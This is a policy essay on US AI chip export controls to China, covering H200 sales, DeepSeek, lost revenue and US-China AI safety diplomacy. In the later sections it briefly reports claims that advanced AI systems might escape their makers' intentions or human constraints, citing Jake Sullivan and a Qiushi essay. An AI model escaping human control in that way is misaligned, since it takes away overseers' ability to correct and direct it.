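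Beijing relented slightly in July, when AI companies were running short of computing power. Buyers had to say how many chips they needed and why a Chinese chip wouldn't do. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) quotes analysts who saw the change as a way to "temporarily ease" the shortage for training while Chinese chipmakers caught up. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reported that Washington had cleared them to buy up to 100,000 each, but that Beijing wanted the rest kept outside the mainland.

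On 17 November Colette Kress, who had become Nvidia's interim chief executive the week before, replacing Jensen Huang, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips to China after selling $2.4 billion of them there in the latest quarter. She gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. That number seems too high for Nvidia's reported sales. Even if all $2.4 billion had paid for those chips, they would have cost only $4,000 each, and an H200 normally sells for tens of thousands. Either Nvidia has not yet booked most of the revenue or the stockpile is smaller.

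China's push for domestic chips therefore did not slow when access to American chips returned. Bresnick describes Beijing's policy as a portfolio in which Chinese companies use American chips where they must, mainly for training, while the state pushes them towards Chinese chips everywhere else. Officials have told data centres to get more than half of their chips from Chinese producers, and chip plants to get half of their tools domestically. On this view, the controls add little to China's motivation, because Beijing already assumes that Washington could cut it off at any time.

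Critics can reply, with some justification, that Beijing assumes this because of the controls. Beijing had long encouraged buyers to prefer Chinese chips, but in mid-2022 a Chinese hedge fund could still own more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s, the best AI chips then on sale. Four years later the government was turning away chips that its own companies were asking for. Although Beijing was already funding self-sufficiency before the controls, it seems to have become willing to go without such chips only after they were imposed.

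If that is right, it weakens the critics' remedy more than their diagnosis. ITIF supported the H200 sales partly because they would divert money from Chinese chipmakers to American ones and keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's software. Beijing anticipated this and let in only enough chips to relieve the shortage. In *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, James (2026) concluded in August that it was already too late for Nvidia.

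### The dispute over DeepSeek

Critics of the controls most often cited R1, the model DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek reported that training V3, the model behind R1, took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips. At $2 an hour, that comes to about $5.6 million, far less than American budgets. One explanation was that a shortage of chips had forced Chinese engineers to be more inventive.

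There is some truth in the argument that the controls spur Chinese innovation. Several of DeepSeek's methods are well suited to getting around the slow link between H800 chips, a problem that engineers with unrestricted chips would have had less reason to work on. Western researchers reproduced some of the results, so the gains were real.

DeepSeek had more chips than the word "scarcity" suggests, however. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* points out that the H800 was legal to sell to China until October 2023, although American officials had understood by December 2022 that the rule wasn't working. The $5.6 million covers a single training run. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation and had spent $1.63 billion on servers. DeepSeek's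 efficiency was also roughly in line with the existing trend. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of about three every year, in America as well as in China.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that the bans on advanced chips were. A shortage of chips can make engineers more inventive and still leave them worse off. DeepSeek published many of its ideas, and a laboratory that used the same ideas with ten times the chips would do better.

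DeepSeek is weak evidence about China's chip industry, because it trained V3 on American chips. The same is true of Chinese models generally. CSIS judged DeepSeek's early 2025 models comparable to the best American ones of mid-2024, and in late 2026 the leading Chinese models are still only some months behind. That counts against predictions that the controls would open a wide gap. But Chinese laboratories still train largely on Nvidia chips, which they buy, rent abroad or obtain from smugglers, and then run the finished models on Chinese chips.

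Supporters of the controls answer that training a good model is only part of the contest, because serving it to millions of users takes far more chips. Demand overwhelmed the Chinese AI company Zhipu after it released a new model, and it capped new daily sign-ups for its coding product at 20 per cent of the earlier number.

### What American companies have lost

The claim about lost revenue is easiest to test for Nvidia, whose results count against it. ITIF (2025) argued that the American market alone is too small to support globally competitive technology companies, and pointed to what the H20 restrictions had cost Nvidia. But in the quarter to 25 October 2026 Nvidia took in $115.8 billion, 103 per cent more than a year earlier, and licensed sales to China made up only about 2 per cent of it. Nvidia's quarterly revenue grew by some $59 billion in that year, so the company is not short of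 money for research.

Demand for Nvidia's chips has also exceeded supply. TSMC's production lines are full, so a chip sold to China is usually one that Nvidia could have sold elsewhere. If the AI boom ended, Chinese sales would matter much more.

The toolmakers are more exposed to losing Chinese sales. China bought more than a third of what Applied Materials and Lam Research sold in their 2024 financial years, partly because Chinese plants were stocking up ahead of new rules. CSIS warned in its first assessment of the controls that such companies could lose the sales that pay for their research and development. The critics' claim is therefore much more plausible for chipmaking tools than for chips, although the public argument has mostly been about Nvidia.

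### Faster than what?

Supporters and critics often cite the same facts for opposite conclusions because they make different comparisons. China makes more and better AI chips than it did in 2022, though it probably would have done so without the controls, given the state's Big Fund for chips and the demand for AI. Huawei has fallen further behind Nvidia since 2019. Nobody can say for sure whether China's chip industry is more advanced than it would have been without the controls.

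The answer also depends on the part of the industry. With access to TSMC, Huawei would almost certainly be selling better chips today, and China's chip designers would be stronger. But SMIC would have fewer customers for its advanced lines, and Chinese toolmakers would have even fewer customers. The controls seem to have hurt the designers and sent more business to the manufacturers and toolmakers, which started further behind.

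A ban on Nvidia's chips increases demand for Huawei's, but a ban on lithography machines reduces the number of chips Huawei can get. With both in force, Huawei has customers it can't supply, which is roughly the situation in 2026. The equipment ban does create a protected market for Chinese toolmakers, so the critics' argument applies to them too, but the effect is slower. McGuire calls advanced chipmaking the hardest thing on earth for China to reproduce, because the tools it lacks are the most complicated machines ever made.

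Most supporters don't claim that this will last forever. Bresnick calls the controls "a delaying tactic that buys the Pentagon time". Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, agrees that they can delay China but argues that they can't secure a lasting American lead without sustained investment at home. If delay is the aim, a stronger Chinese industry in the 2030s could be a large drawback of the policy, but it wouldn't prove that the policy failed. Whether the delay justifies that drawback depends, again, on how quickly AI develops.

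The US could try selling China chips while refusing it the machines to make them. In theory, this would take customers from Huawei and also limit what Huawei could make. But the H200 episode suggests that Beijing would let in only enough American chips to keep its AI companies going and save the rest of the market for Huawei.

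## Whether the controls close off cooperation on AI risk

Some critics also say that the chip controls make AI more dangerous. They reason that Chinese officials conclude from the controls that the United States wants China to fail, and so suspect that American proposals to limit dangerous AI are another form of containment. Scientists from the two countries work together less, so each government knows less about the other's problems. Developers on both sides expect no restraint from their rivals and cut corners on safety to keep up.

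The claim that the controls close off cooperation is most plausible for agreements that would require disclosure. If the two governments agreed to limit the largest training runs and allow inspections, China would have to declare its biggest data centres and the chips in them. Some of those chips are probably smuggled, so the declaration would give the US Commerce Department leads. A Chinese laboratory that reported an accident with a new model would take a similar risk, because the report might also reveal what the model could do and which chips had trained it.

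### What Quincy's authors say about AI

Quincy's writers make this argument mostly about science, climate and diplomacy. *A Program for Progressive China Policy* (Werner 2024) calls climate change and pandemics the real existential threats to people in both countries, and argues that a great-power conflict would draw talent, money and political attention away from them. Werner does not apply this reasoning to AI, though he could. Neither his 2023 brief, *Common Good Diplomacy*, nor his May 2026 policy note mentions AI.

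Some evidence in the 2023 brief also fits poorly with the claim that the controls close off cooperation. To show that China would cooperate, Werner quotes Xi Jinping's offer to work with President Biden on climate change, the recovery from Covid and regional disputes. Xi made the offer in Bali in November 2022, five weeks after the chip controls, which Werner mentions as one of the provocations Xi had to overlook. Beijing had cut off negotiations that August, before the controls, over House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

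Simon and Wagner come closer to the AI argument in their November 2025 paper. They describe much the same spiral of suspicion as Werner and list AI safety among the problems that cross borders. They expect researchers to settle many AI safety norms long before governments write them into law, but their main worry is that Americans will lose influence over those norms by staying away. They do not argue that chip controls make an AI catastrophe more likely. The direct claim that rival blocs can't solve AI safety separately comes instead from groups such as the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

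### The fall in joint research

As evidence that scientific contact is shrinking, Simon and Wagner count papers with authors in both the US and China. US National Science Foundation figures show a fall of 18 per cent, from about 55,000 in 2017 to 45,000 in 2022. Data from Clarivate, which indexes journals, show a similar fall between 2017 and 2024. Over those seven years, joint papers between Americans and Europeans rose by 21 per cent and those between Americans and Indians nearly doubled, so American scientists were not simply withdrawing from foreign work.

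Simon and Wagner used another index, Scopus, to examine joint work on particular subjects over ten years. Joint work on advanced neural networks, the technology behind modern AI, fell by 53.64 per cent, while joint work on liver disease rose by 55.56 per cent. They give only percentages, so it is hard to know how many papers are involved. Joint work on one method of water treatment also fell, by 45.83 per cent, which security fears don't obviously explain.

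This decline began five years before the chip controls, so they can't have started it. Simon and Wagner link its timing to the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against economic espionage that began in 2018 and investigated many academics. They also blame visa restrictions, and note that Chinese scientists need foreign partners less than they used to. Papers often take years to appear, so later figures may still show some effect of the controls. But restricting chip sales doesn't stop researchers from writing papers together the way refusing them visas often does.

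Their remedy, "smart openness", would sort research by risk. Scientists would enter each joint project in a secure registry, listing the participants, the funding and the plans for the data. Projects on a green list, such as earthquake research, would go ahead automatically. A panel would review amber projects, and officials would reject red ones. AI ethics might be green, general optimisation algorithms amber, and AI for military targeting red. The design of leading-edge chips would probably also be red. Simon and Wagner want the lists tied to Commerce's export-control lists, so they accept much the same boundary in research that Werner attacks in trade.

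Technical work on AI safety fits awkwardly into this scheme because much of it aims to make models follow instructions reliably, which also makes them more useful to an army. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that sharing the "seatbelts and brakes" could help Chinese organisations drive faster. American officials once had a similar worry about giving Pakistan the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a government more confident of its control might keep its weapons closer to launch. Washington would have this reason for caution even without the chip controls.

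### What the two governments have agreed

In November 2023, four weeks after Commerce tightened the chip controls, Biden and Xi agreed to open a channel on AI. Their officials met in Geneva the following May. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because Washington sent technology specialists, while the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's North American department led Beijing's delegation. According to DesPardes' *Managing the Sino-American AI Race*, the Chinese delegation objected to the export controls.

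Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi summit in Beijing should make shared AI risks a priority* pointed out that the two governments then held no further round of talks for two years. This gap is the critics' best evidence from diplomacy. The controls may well have contributed to it, but the change of president and the 2025 tariff war may have too.

Biden and Xi did reach one agreement in November 2024, affirming that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* calls it a "modest accord", and it was not binding. Brookings says each government already favoured the policy for its own reasons, so they only had to negotiate when and where to announce it. A month later, eleven days after the third round of chip controls, the two governments renewed their science agreement. The new version covers only basic research.

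Official talks on AI revived in 2026, after Trump had loosened the controls. He discussed AI guardrails and Nvidia's H200 chips with Xi in Beijing in May, according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reported that China's foreign ministry then announced a dialogue between the two governments. During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two sides agreed to hold the next round in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to the Chinese announcement carried in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House said both leaders had settled on the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) still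 uses the term AI.

The hardest test of whether new controls make Beijing refuse to discuss AI safety came in November. Xi received Trump in Shenzhen on the 19th, the day Washington's new rule on renting chips abroad took effect, and the two leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported a further understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI.

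The simple version of the critics' claim is therefore wrong, since Beijing has repeatedly made agreements on AI while the controls were in force, once within days of a new control. But those agreements require very little of either government, and nobody has to open a data centre or hand over a test result. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it will keep humans involved in military decisions. The incident channel could be different if a Chinese laboratory ever uses it to report an accident that its government would rather hide. Until something like that happens, the record can't show whether the controls prevent cooperation that requires trust.

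### The case for keeping the pressure on

Supporters of the controls also appeal to safety, arguing that a lead gives American laboratories time for testing. With a nine-month lead, they can spend six months testing a dangerous model and still release it first, which they can't do with a one-month lead. Jake Sullivan, who announced the policy of keeping the largest possible lead, sees no conflict between that policy and diplomacy. In Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, he defends his efforts to keep the United States ahead and also calls for direct talks with China about AI systems that might escape their makers' intentions.

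The argument is sound, but it depends on someone using the lead to work on safety. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank that opposes arms control for AI, describes a US administration that is publicly committed to winning a race and has removed its predecessor's AI regulations "in service of speed". An American laboratory may also care more about its American competitors than about Chinese ones, in which case a nine-month lead over China would do little to reassure it.

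Werner's briefs and Simon and Wagner's paper do not take up this argument, but other critics have. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the idea of compute as a chokepoint partly to researchers concerned with AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* accepts that the controls have slowed China's progress but argues that they only postpone the inevitable. A March 2025 Lawfare article responds to Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who had called for tighter chip controls. It argues that a closer race gives both sides more reason to declare a truce, and that if they reach transformative AI at about the same time, neither can use it to overturn the balance of power.

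The Lawfare argument depends heavily on the truce. Two equal rivals can both slow down if they trust each other, but without that trust they are in the worst position of all, because neither can risk losing a month. So the argument holds only if each side has some way to check on the other, and the governments have not begun to build one.

A second argument for the controls is that they give Washington something to trade. Werner accepts the general principle, writing in his May 2026 note that the United States has "considerable leverage" over China because China wants access to the American market, and that this leverage will shrink as China advances. A supporter of the controls could say the same about chips.

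So far, though, Washington has traded chip concessions for magnets and money, not for promises about AI safety. Beijing's reluctance to let its companies buy the H200 also suggests that offering finished chips would gain Washington little. Chipmaking equipment might be worth more to China, but the controls on it are the ones Washington would least like to give up. Brookings advises keeping export controls out of the AI talks altogether. That seems sensible, since otherwise every safety meeting could turn into a trade meeting, as partly happened in Geneva.

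Other supporters doubt that Beijing would accept serious limits on any terms. The Institute for Peace & Diplomacy (2026) cites Chris McGuire's judgement that China's AI priorities are driven mainly by fear of falling further behind the United States, rather than fear of terrorists or criminals obtaining dangerous models. If he is right, the two governments are negotiating about different problems. But his premise also supports the critics' case, because the controls are meant to make China fall further behind, and a government preoccupied with catching up will pay less attention to safety.

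Other evidence also suggests that Chinese concern about AI is real. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in an outlet this authoritative, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The essay doesn't commit the party to any policy, and the party has reasons to look responsible abroad. But Qiushi is written mainly for party officials, and the party would be unlikely to tell them that AI might kill everyone if it were preparing them for a race without limits.

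Washington is holding back too. Brookings' *Can the US and China cooperate on AI* predicts that neither side will accept binding limits on military AI. In Shenzhen, Trump spoke against global rules while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi's preferred forum may have been one obstacle. In 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which the National Institute for Public Policy regards as a rival to the American and British institutes that test advanced models. Simon and Wagner argue that Washington should help shape such a body, or propose another, instead of boycotting it and leaving the rules to China.

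### What the critics would do instead

In 2023 Werner proposed "common good diplomacy" as an alternative. He asks American leaders to stop opposing every Chinese initiative and to judge each one by whether it eases the scarcity that sets the two countries against each other. They would start with climate change and development in poor countries, then invite China to help write new global guidelines for economic statecraft. Export controls would seem to belong in those guidelines, but Werner does not say so, or say which controls fair rules would allow. He wants the United States to keep pushing back when China uses trade to coerce its neighbours, but he does not discuss what the Chinese military might do with American chips.

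In his 2024 programme for American progressives, he is more openly hostile to the controls. He criticises Biden for trying to deny China advanced semiconductors and for defending a "stranglehold" on advanced technology. He would loosen intellectual property rules and let every country support its own industries. These positions suggest he would allow more chip sales to China, but he does not say whether he would drop the controls entirely or go back to keeping China a generation or two behind.

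The programme does deal with military questions, mostly nuclear and naval. Werner wants arms control talks, and faults Biden for not answering a Chinese proposal of February 2024 that all nuclear powers promise not to use nuclear weapons first. (China has long made that promise, so it would have given up little.) He also wants the United States to station fewer forces near China and to concentrate on denying China control of the surrounding seas and skies in a war. Better Chinese military AI would presumably make that plan harder to carry out, but Werner does not discuss how much harder.

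His 2026 policy note is the most practical of the three but the furthest from chips, because it concerns Chinese money and technology coming into the United States rather than American technology going to China. Chinese companies would build factories there under conditions on technology transfer, labour standards and local supply, while the US government watched for security risks. A similar bargain for chips might require Chinese buyers to accept inspections in return for supply. Werner does not propose this, and it would be harder to enforce, because American inspectors would need Beijing's permission to enter a data centre in Inner Mongolia but not a battery plant in Michigan.
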